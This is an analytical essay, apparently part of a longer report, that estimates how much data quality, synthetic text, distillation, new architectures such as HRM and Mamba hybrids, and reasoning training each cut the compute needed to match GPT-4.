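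Data's lead is less clear when the data and the recipe change together. Multiplying their separate gains gives 44×, but the measured joint gain was 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. If both separate gains were measured from the 2019 combination, the split depends on which change comes first. Switching to the new data first cuts the compute needed by 12×, and the new recipe then cuts it by only a further 1.25×. Switching to the new recipe first cuts it by 3.7×, and the new data then cuts it by a further 4× or so. Data contributes more in either order, but the two are almost equal when the recipe changes first.

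The largest budget was also only one two-millionth of GPT-4's. The researchers suspect that filtering matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text, while a large model can absorb nearly everything. They think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment this small would not show.

At 1.57× a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen by about 3.5× by the end of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 had already achieved a larger reduction a year earlier. But the experiment left out synthetic text, experts' answers and all post-training, and most of its datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages.

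### Filtering and mixing web text

The best public account of how filtering works comes from Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started with 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and extracted the main text of each page. They removed adult sites, non-English text, duplicates, and pages with signs of poor quality, such as many very short lines.

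To test each step, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data. They trained two models on each version of the data, each on a different random sample, to reduce the risk of being misled by a lucky sample. In all, they trained over 70 models.

Surprisingly, removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once barely helped. In one old snapshot, it deleted 90% of the text, and the remaining 10% was worse than the deleted text, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better.

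The final dataset, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues then made a smaller one, FineWeb-Edu, by selecting educational pages:

1. Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value to schoolchildren.
2. The researchers trained a small, cheap classifier to predict those ratings.
3. They ran the classifier on all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens.

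Models trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for models trained on as much of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. Reaching a similar score with the next best public dataset took a model of the same size 300 billion tokens, and so about eight times as much compute. Running the classifier that selected FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb took 6,000 chip-hours, under 0.3% of the chip-hours used in DeepSeek-V3's main training run.

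But an MMLU score of 33.6% is less than nine points above guessing and far below GPT-4's 86.4%, so the eightfold saving may not hold at GPT-4's level. Filtering also changes what a model is good at. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and general web pages.

Developers can recover some of what filtering loses by mixing sources. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a more varied and conversational dataset. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, while those trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched FineWeb-Edu alone on the tests where FineWeb-Edu was strongest. The mix also provides 5.1 trillion tokens, whereas strict filtering leaves too little text for a large training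 run.

### Synthetic text and Phi-4

Developers who run short of good text can have a model write more. For Phi-4, Microsoft made 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, about 400 billion tokens in all (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*). For each, a language model took "seeds", passages from good web pages, books and code, and rewrote them as exercises, discussions or worked reasoning. The model then criticised and revised its own drafts.

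For questions without reliable answers, they had a model answer each one several times. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. For the rest, they used the most common answer. They also ran synthetic code to check that it worked.

Abdin and colleagues think synthetic text is easier to learn from because each step follows from the one before. A person may write the answer to a maths problem before the working, which forces a model to predict the answer before it has processed any reasoning. Synthetic text also resembles the conversations the model will later have with users.

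| Source | Share of training | Different tokens | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Books, papers and similar sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Phi-4's training made nearly 14 passes through the synthetic text. In smaller tests, 12 passes through synthetic text gave better MMLU scores than 4 passes plus fresh web pages. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text scored 12.1 points higher than its predecessor, Phi-3, on HumanEval's programming problems, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Abdin and colleagues therefore kept some web pages in the mix.

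Phi-4's main training run used about 10 trillion tokens. With 14 billion parameters, that works out to 8.4e23 FLOP, which is 1/25 of GPT-4's compute and slightly below the range estimated earlier for Phi-4. The table compares Phi-4 with Phi-3, its teacher GPT-4o and the original GPT-4. The original GPT-4's scores come from other sources and were measured under slightly different test conditions.

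| Test | Phi-3 (14B) | Phi-4 | GPT-4o | Original GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.9 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| GPQA | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 | 31.0 |
| MATH | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 | 52.9 |
| HumanEval | 67.8 | 82.6 | 90.6 | 67.0 |
| SimpleQA | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 | – |

Phi-4 has almost the same architecture as Phi-3 and the same number of parameters, so better data probably accounts for much of the difference in their performance. But Phi-4 led Phi-3 on MATH by only about 9 points before post-training, compared with 36 after it. The two comparisons use different prompts, but they suggest that much of the gain came from post-training rather than the synthetic textbooks.

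Phi-4 beats its teacher on GPQA and MATH, which Abdin and colleagues take as evidence that their methods go beyond copying. It also beats much larger models on American mathematics contests held in November 2024, after data collection had ended, so it can't have memorised the questions. Its factual recall is very weak by comparison. Part of the fall in its SimpleQA score may come from post-training that discouraged made-up answers, but synthetic exercises are also a poor way to learn obscure facts.

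### Two ways to learn from a teacher

Distillation means training a "student" model on what a stronger "teacher" produces. In the older form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text reads "She poured a cup of" and the next word is "tea". Ordinary training raises the student's probability for "tea" and lowers it for everything else. A teacher might give "tea" 50%, "coffee" 40% and "gravel" almost nothing, so the student also learns that "coffee" would have been a sensible guess. The student minimises

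loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a),

where the sum runs over every possible next token a, p(a) is the teacher's probability and q(a) the student's. Ordinary training uses the same formula with p = 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the rest.

In the other form, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so developers can use a rival's model through its public service. Some people object to calling this distillation, but the term is still commonly used.

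An early success was DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold reduction if BERT's own training is excluded, but training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

More recent evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to teach smaller Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares these models' scores on the AIME mathematics contest and two other benchmarks.

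| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student beats GPT-4's 31% on GPQA. If Alibaba trained the underlying model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the largest Qwen2.5, training it took about 1.6e23 FLOP, or 1/130 of GPT-4's training compute. Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, which adds almost nothing to the student's own training compute.

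Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved these students several times their pre-training compute on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The large gap between these estimates is a reason to doubt that either applies generally. Savings appear smaller in broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method.

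If distillation reduced the compute needed by several times, that would be enough to explain the factor of 2 to 9 that architecture does not account for in Gemma 3 27B. This explanation is plausible because Google has used distillation in the main training of its Gemma models, but it is not based on a measurement.

### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran the most careful experiments on training a student model on a teacher's probabilities. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They varied each model's size and amount of training separately, much as the Chinchilla team had varied parameters and tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's final loss.

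The teacher's size and amount of training text affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Lowering that loss usually improved the student, but beyond some point it made the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. According to them, the student can no longer imitate the teacher closely enough to benefit from its improvements.

They also found that distillation can't beat ordinary training when the student has enough text and compute. Below a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size, distillation needs less compute than ordinary training, but only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. These results concern loss on web text, so they don't show how much training on a teacher's written solutions improves a model's scores on reasoning tests.

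The following example uses hypothetical students to show how the accounting works. The teacher took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, like GPT-4, and has about 270 billion active parameters. Each student has 3 billion active parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7e23 FLOP. The teacher also writes 100 billion tokens for each student. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so this adds 5.4e22 FLOP. If n students share the teacher,

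compute per student = 2.7e23 + 5.4e22 + 2.1e25 / n.

| Students sharing the teacher | Compute per student | Saving against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13e25 | none |
| 10 | 2.4e24 | 8.7× |
| 100 | 5.3e23 | 39× |
| 1,000 | 3.5e23 | 61× |
| Teacher's training not counted | 3.2e23 | 65× |
| No teacher compute counted | 2.7e23 | 78× |

The student is the same in every row, but the saving ranges from none to 78-fold. A newcomer who can use an existing teacher is right to ignore the compute used to train it, but an estimate of how much the field's methods have improved should include that compute, because the newcomer's saving depends on someone else's large training run.

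Learning from probabilities can take more compute. The teacher has to process every token the student trains on, which takes 2 FLOP per teacher parameter, while training the student takes 6 FLOP per student parameter. A teacher with 270 billion parameters would therefore use 30 times as much compute as training a student with 3 billion, or 8.1e24 FLOP. That would leave a compute saving of only about 2.5×, even without counting the teacher's training. Developers can avoid most of this extra compute by using a smaller teacher, distilling on less text or storing the probabilities to reuse for several students.

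### Why a teacher does little for the frontier

A student model can match an older model's performance with little compute because its teacher has already learned to produce good answers. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill. Distillation therefore speeds up catch-up much more than it speeds up frontier progress.

Distillation can still help at the frontier, though. Busbridge and colleagues trained some students that had a lower loss than their teachers. A developer can also have a model attempt each problem many times and keep only the answers that pass a check. These answers are better than the model's usual output, so a new model trained on them can improve on its teacher. But this uses extra compute and works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

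Distillation also makes catch-up depend on the growth of the largest models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that small models keep improving because their teachers do, which he uses to explain why running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. The same explanation applies to training a small model to GPT-4's level. If the largest models had stopped improving in 2023, developers would have had no R1 or GPT-4o to distill, and even perfect distillation would have helped less. Some of the fast catch-up between 2023 and 2025 was therefore a by-product of rising spending on frontier models.

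### Evidence that data mattered less

Because the NanoGPT speedrun holds data fixed, Gundlach used attempts to recreate GPT-2 to estimate the effect of data. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag with under 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, while OpenAI's original processed about 100 billion tokens in training. Better data seems to have given a gain of 3 to 4 times for the largest GPT-2 and about 10 times for the smallest.

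But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset around ten times over, and didn't balance the model's size and the amount of training well. Karpathy used fresh text and balanced the two better. Gundlach concludes that OpenAI could have saved much of the compute with more text of the same quality, and that using data well mattered more than improving it. He guesses that better data quality alone improved compute efficiency by 2 to 4 times at a fixed dataset size.

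Avoiding repeated text can't explain most of the 12-fold gain in the experiment on Patel's website. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the experiment's largest budget would train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText. The larger gain may instead reflect the choice of tests. Gundlach worries that FineWeb-Edu might happen to suit HellaSwag, but in the *SmolLM2* comparison DCLM did better than FineWeb-Edu on that test. A comparison on MMLU might well show a larger gain from FineWeb-Edu than Gundlach estimates. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

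The type of measurement may also explain why Gundlach's group attributed only a factor of 3 to data. Synthetic exercises and experts' answers mainly help a model answer questions, so they could have little effect on how well it predicts text.

A different objection is that adding distilled models barely changed Ho and colleagues' main estimate in the Rosetta Stone study. This is weak evidence on its own, since distilled models are rarely the most capable. But the result also hardly changed for the most compute-efficient models, where distillation should matter most.

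| Family used to measure the effect of compute | Without distilled models | With distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8× a year | 9× a year |
| Llama 2 | 4× a year | 4× a year |
| Llama 3.1 | 30× a year | 30× a year |

If distillation were behind most of the progress, leaving out the distilled models should have lowered these rates. But nobody outside the companies knows which models to leave out. Ho and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose distillation, that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5, and that many recent models probably trained on unknown amounts of synthetic text. Some of the models they kept were probably partly distilled, so their test could easily miss a large effect.

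Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that Millidge had made the best case for data, and Ho agreed that data had driven much of the progress. But he wasn't convinced that the numbers supported Millidge's argument, because studies that try to exclude distillation also find very fast progress.

### How much open models owe to distillation

Distillation had become a political issue by 2026. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times the number needed to distil R1. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a company come close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It also considers it unlikely that a student model a hundred times smaller than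 its teacher would keep the same range of abilities.

Distillation can't explain all of these companies' progress. *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's point that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Owners of the strongest models can also limit distillation by restricting access to them.

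A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation only appear to match the originals, and only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, and cited the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. One model's strength in one field doesn't refute the general pattern, especially since its developer may have trained that skill separately. Matching GPT-4 is also much easier than matching the closed models of 2026. A model distilled from a modern one could fall well short of it and still do better than GPT-4 on most tests, though probably not on tests of obscure facts.

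## The case that a design other than the transformer could match GPT-4 cheaply

A design other than the transformer might cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 all at once, rather than step by step as better data and gradual improvements to the transformer do. In July 2025, testingthewaters, a user of the online forum LessWrong, gave about a 75% chance in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* that a small model of a new kind would match GPT-4 by 1 February 2026. The first language model built on the post's favoured design came out in May 2026 and scored well below GPT-4 on most tests.

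Some models that replace much of the transformer's attention reached GPT-4's level in 2025. But their main advantage is speed, and they probably took about as much compute to train as the best transformers of their size.

### The argument for a sudden gain

Developers train transformers on random samples of text and then stop updating them. Testingthewaters thinks this is why transformers need so much text. People learn continuously and use what they remember to predict what comes next. Testingthewaters's post lists several designs meant to learn more from each example. Some revise an internal state many times before answering, while "test-time training" updates part of the network as it reads.

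Part of the case was that the human brain, which runs on about as much power as a lightbulb, proves that much more efficient learning is possible. One reader replied that the brain's low power use mostly reflects its hardware, since simulating a whole brain would take the world's largest supercomputer. The brain's energy use is therefore weak evidence of how many FLOP a better algorithm would need.

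The post's most promising candidate was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and had beaten OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of visual puzzles. Testingthewaters assumed that o3-mini had hundreds of billions of parameters and calculated a 3,700-fold efficiency gain. Even if much of that gain disappeared at larger scale, the rest would far exceed any trend in transformer efficiency.

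### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network with two modules that run at different speeds. Both consist of transformer layers, so the new part is how the network uses them. The fast module has a state z_L and the slow module a state z_H. With x as the puzzle, the updates are

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step,

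z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps.

A network that feeds its state back into itself tends to settle quickly, after which further steps change almost nothing. In HRM, each update of the slow module gives the fast one a new problem, so the computation continues for longer. After several of these cycles, the network produces an answer and an estimate of whether to stop. If it continues, it starts another pass from its current state.

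Training a looped network normally requires storing every intermediate state to work out how each affected the error. HRM uses only the last state of each module, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. HRM's training also scores the answer after every pass, which teaches the network to improve a partly correct answer.

Wang and colleagues trained HRM from scratch on about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for the high-effort version of o3-mini. In ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links the grids in each pair and applies it to a new grid. HRM also did well on hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes, where the language models Wang and colleagues tested scored zero. The paper describes HRM's Sudoku accuracy as nearly perfect, but the near-perfect results it plots come from models trained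 on 3.8 million puzzles, not 1,000.

### What the ablations found

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, checked these results in August 2025. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time.

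| Change | Result on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | score doubles |
| Training with up to 16 passes, then answering after one | over 15 points higher than training with one |
| Training only on the puzzles in the test set | 31%, down from 41% |

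Most of the gain came from repeated refinement, especially during training, and little from the hierarchy. Even the 5-point difference may partly reflect compute, because HRM used more than the transformer. Wang and colleagues reported that HRM more than doubled a transformer's score. Much of the disagreement is probably because ARC Prize kept the refinement loop when it swapped in the transformer.

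In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight. The simpler network did as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

ARC Prize also found that when HRM solves a puzzle, it is given only the new grid and a label for the puzzle, not the worked examples. It therefore has to learn the rule for each label during training. This is fair, because training used only the worked examples and not the test answers. But HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose label was missing from its training, whereas a language model can attempt a new problem from its description alone.

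The Tiny Recursive Model, an even smaller network, soon did better. Jolicoeur-Martineau built it at Samsung and described it in *Less is More* (2025). It has only two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a scratchpad, updates the scratchpad several times, then revises the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and *Less is More* won first place among that year's ARC Prize papers (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). According to *Speed is Confidence* (2026), the model solves about 86% of the hard Sudoku puzzles.

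The Tiny Recursive Model also depends on labels, and its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 falls to zero when the label is blank or random. It also solves up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and picks the most common answer, which adds nearly 11 points. It beats HRM with about a quarter of the parameters, which suggests that avoiding overfitting matters more than size when there are so few examples. In language modelling, where text is plentiful, larger models usually do better.

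### Why success on puzzles doesn't carry over to language

A model can solve a Sudoku from the rules and the grid alone, but to answer a question about history it needs stored facts. At two bytes per parameter, HRM takes up 54 megabytes. A reader of *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* doubted that a file that size could hold both language and reasonable general knowledge. Testingthewaters agreed that HRM would need to be much larger to use language, but expected it to match frontier models with a tenth to a hundredth of their parameters.

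The 3,700-fold figure compares a specialized puzzle-solving model with a general one. Another reader pointed out that AlphaZero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level, probably had about 23 million parameters, nearly the same as HRM. This doesn't imply that AlphaZero's design could match GPT-4 with a few billion parameters, and the same reasoning applies to HRM. Parameter counts also don't reflect the extra computation from reusing parameters. A network that uses each parameter four times per token does roughly four times the computation in its forward pass as one that uses each parameter once.

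Forecasting HRM's performance on language would have required a scaling curve over several model sizes, but its creators had reported no tests on text. One commenter added that HRM's creators probably wouldn't have published the design if they had seen a way to reach GPT-4's level within six months.

After ARC Prize's analysis and the release of GPT-5, testingthewaters became less confident in the specific forecast but still expected this line of research to produce surprises.

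### The market on an HRM language model

The Manifold question *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* turned the forecast into a bet with three conditions:

- The model had to be based mainly on HRM, though it could include parts of a transformer.
- It had to have fewer than 100 billion parameters.
- It had to beat GPT-4 on at least half of the benchmarks that both had taken, out of those in the main tables of OpenAI's technical report, plus TruthfulQA.

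The probability was 12% soon after the question opened and 9% in October 2025. A commenter warned against taking 9% literally, since betting against an unlikely event ties up money for a small return. The size limit of 100 billion parameters, about an eighteenth of GPT-4's rumoured total, was generous, and training compute was unlimited. The traders' doubts were about the architecture, since several transformers had already met the other two conditions or come close.

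*2025 in AI predictions* (2026), a forecast review published on 2 January, marked the original prediction false. Testingthewaters pointed out that the prediction still had a month left. No qualifying model seems to have appeared in that month, so the market should have resolved NO under its terms.

### HRM-Text

Sapient Intelligence (2026), the Singapore company behind HRM, launched a language version with 1 billion parameters on 18 May. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training took 46 hours on 16 H100 chips and cost about $1,500. The paper puts the training compute at 1e21 FLOP, about 1/21,000 of GPT-4's.

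The team changed the training method as well as the design. They trained HRM-Text only on pairs of instructions and responses, and computed the loss only on the responses. Each token in the instruction can also draw on the whole instruction, whereas in an ordinary language model it can draw only on earlier tokens. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time at equal training compute. The last column gives the original GPT-4's scores from OpenAI's report, except for the MATH score, which comes from the comparison in *ChatGLM*.

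| Test | Ordinary 1B transformer | Loss on responses only | Whole instruction visible | HRM-Text | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.6 | 47.7 | 53.2 | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| ARC (school science) | 51.9 | 62.9 | 74.3 | 81.9 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag | 32.5 | 41.6 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande | 48.5 | 60.9 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 38.2 | 54.2 | 75.3 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
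| GSM8K | 48.4 | 69.8 | 75.1 | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| MATH | 35.4 | 47.0 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 52.9 |

HRM-Text beats GPT-4 on DROP and MATH despite costing so little. But MATH isn't in the main tables of OpenAI's report, so it wouldn't count under the market's rules. HRM-Text would have beaten GPT-4 on only one test out of six, and would have failed even if it had come out on time.

The architecture added 7 to 16 points. On every test except HellaSwag, that was less than the combined gain from the two training changes, which a transformer can also use. A 3-billion-parameter transformer trained with both changes and about the same compute as HRM-Text scored 56.7% on MMLU, four points below HRM-Text. If MMLU scores rise with compute as MMLU-Pro scores do in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, those four points are equivalent to about 1.6 times the compute. That gain is useful but far smaller than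 the 96- to 432-fold savings that Wang and colleagues report against models from Google, Alibaba and others.

Much of the larger saving probably comes from data. HRM-Text's main source was a large collection of instructions that includes FLAN, which turns the training questions of many academic tests into exercises. This is close to the exam coaching that Millidge described. Wang and colleagues looked for test questions in the training data and found a possible effect on scores only for DROP, where the model still scored 81.1% on the clean questions. But training on similar questions can raise a score even if the test questions themselves are not in the data. Stronger models also generated some of the maths solutions in the training data, so the $1,500 leaves out part of the cost.

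Recurrence alone does not guarantee good results. Huginn, another recurrent language model, used 127 times as much compute as HRM-Text but scored 31.4% on MMLU. The Tiny Recursive Model shares one network between the two roles, and this approach became unstable in a 1-billion-parameter version with fewer repetitions.

Wang and colleagues tested HRM-Text at only two sizes, 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, which differ by a factor of two in compute. That range is too small to predict how the design would perform with thousands of times more compute.

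### Why cheaper attention saves little in training

Other alternatives to the transformer have been trained with much more compute, and most aim to make attention more efficient. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. But these comparisons account for a small part of the compute used to train a large model on texts of ordinary length.

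A typical transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, and passing a token through them takes about 24d² FLOP. In a text of n tokens, comparing a token with the earlier ones and combining the results takes about 2nd FLOP more on average. Relative to the rest of the layer, attention's extra cost is therefore

2nd / 24d² = n / 12d.

At GPT-3's width of 12,288, with texts of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 6% to the computation in the rest of the layer, so even attention that required no computation would cut training compute by only about 5%. With texts of a million tokens, attention would take nearly seven times as much computation as the rest of the layer. The main savings are therefore in reading and writing very long texts. To match GPT-4 with much less training compute, a new design would have to learn more from each FLOP.

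### State-space models, linear attention and hybrids

A state-space model replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a state of fixed size. For each new token x_t, it computes

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t and y_t = C_t h_t,

where h is the state, y is the output and A, B and C are matrices. In the best-known version, Mamba (2023), these matrices depend on the current token, so the network can learn what to keep and what to let fade. Each new token takes the same time and memory however long the text is.

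The drawback is that a fixed state can't hold everything. Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) by comparing Mamba and transformer models with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but did worse on those that required copying text exactly or learning from examples in the prompt, such as finding a number in a phone book.

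A hybrid that kept a few attention layers did better, beating the transformer on all 12 standard tests by an average of 2.65 points after 3.5 trillion tokens of training. Nvidia also predicted it would generate text up to eight times faster. The accuracy gain implies some saving in training compute, but far less than tenfold.

Linear attention also compresses the past. It adds each token's key k and value v to a matrix S and reads from it with a query q:

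S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ and output = S_t q_t.

As more pairs go into the same matrix, they interfere with one another more. Newer versions remove an old value before writing a new one. Most large models still keep some full attention. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. In Moonshot's 2025 scaling experiments, it was about 1.16 times as compute-efficient in training as a version with full attention throughout. It also used up to 75% less memory for earlier tokens and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

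If a gain of 1.16× held at GPT-4's scale, it would lower the training requirement from 2.1e25 FLOP to 1.8e25. Larger claimed gains usually combine several changes. Alibaba said that its hybrid Qwen3-Next beat Qwen3-32B at under a tenth of the training cost, but Qwen3-Next is also a mixture of experts with only 3 billion active parameters, compared with 32 billion for Qwen3-32B. That difference alone could explain a tenfold saving.

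By 2026, hybrids were competitive with ordinary transformers. *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which combines Mamba-2 layers, attention and a mixture of experts. It has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and was faster than other models of its size. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which had built a 456-billion-parameter model that mostly used linear attention, went back to full attention for its M2 model in late 2025.

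A smaller model in the same family, Nemotron 3 Nano, came out in December 2025, just before the deadline for matching GPT-4. Nvidia reported that it was more accurate than gpt-oss-20b and a later version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on popular benchmarks, and up to 3.3 times faster. It almost certainly matches GPT-4 on the reasoning tests where those two models do. With about 3 billion active parameters, it probably took roughly as much compute to train as Qwen3-30B-A3B. So a partly different architecture had matched GPT-4 on such tests with far less compute, but a transformer had already done so in April with about as much as Nemotron 3 Nano used.

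### Text diffusion

To train a diffusion model, the developer hides a random share of the tokens and the model predicts them. When it writes, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in several at each step, rather than working from left to right. It can therefore produce text faster than a model that writes one token at a time.

Diffusion seems to be at a disadvantage in training. Nie and colleagues estimated in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024) that it needs about 16 times as much compute as an ordinary transformer to reach the same loss. The gap stayed roughly constant as compute grew, so larger training runs would not close it. The estimate may be too high, because they could calculate only an upper limit on diffusion's loss. Nie and colleagues later trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. At budgets of up to 1e23 FLOP, diffusion did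 about as well as ordinary training on the same data across six tests, including MMLU, so even this result shows no saving in training compute.

The larger LLaDA2.0, released in late 2025, has 100 billion parameters, but its developers made it by converting a model already trained to write from left to right. Most of its ability may therefore come from that earlier training, which should count toward its total training compute.

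Traders on Manifold continued to doubt that any alternative would overtake the transformer soon. The market *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* resolves yes if a clearly different design is on par with transformers at most tasks by the end of 2026 and significantly better in some important way. Diffusion models and major hybrids can qualify, but another change like mixture of experts can't. The probability was 39% in September 2025, when six people had traded, and 28% in May 2026, when 22 had.

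## What each estimate leaves out of the cost

gpt-oss-20b took about 70 times less compute to train than GPT-4, while DeepSeek-V3 took only 6.4 times less. Those figures leave out the compute each model uses to answer questions, and gpt-oss-20b writes much longer answers. Including that compute can make the two models' savings nearly equal. Many rival estimates of yearly progress also disagree because they count different resources or rely on tests that suit newer models.

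### Longer answers in place of more training

At about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token,

inference compute per answer = 2 × active parameters × tokens written.

A model makes another pass through its network for each extra token it generates, so writing out intermediate steps can give it more computation on a hard question without more parameters. Its developer can reach a given score with a smaller training run, but whoever runs the model then pays for the longer answers every time.

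A model has to learn to use the extra tokens well. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning and then from reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain. They fitted an S-curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to calculate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to score as well as o1. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×.

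One of the pairs was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Users can run the newer model with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the benefit of reasoning training from that of longer answers. The two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold gain splits into roughly 3× from each. The 3× from training may also be partly due to length, since with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning it on multiplied the tokens by another 10 to 20.

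These figures are rough, and they assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The gain also depends on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock mathematics contest as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and the gain was very small on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. Someone who used GPT-4 mainly to edit prose would probably benefit little from reasoning.

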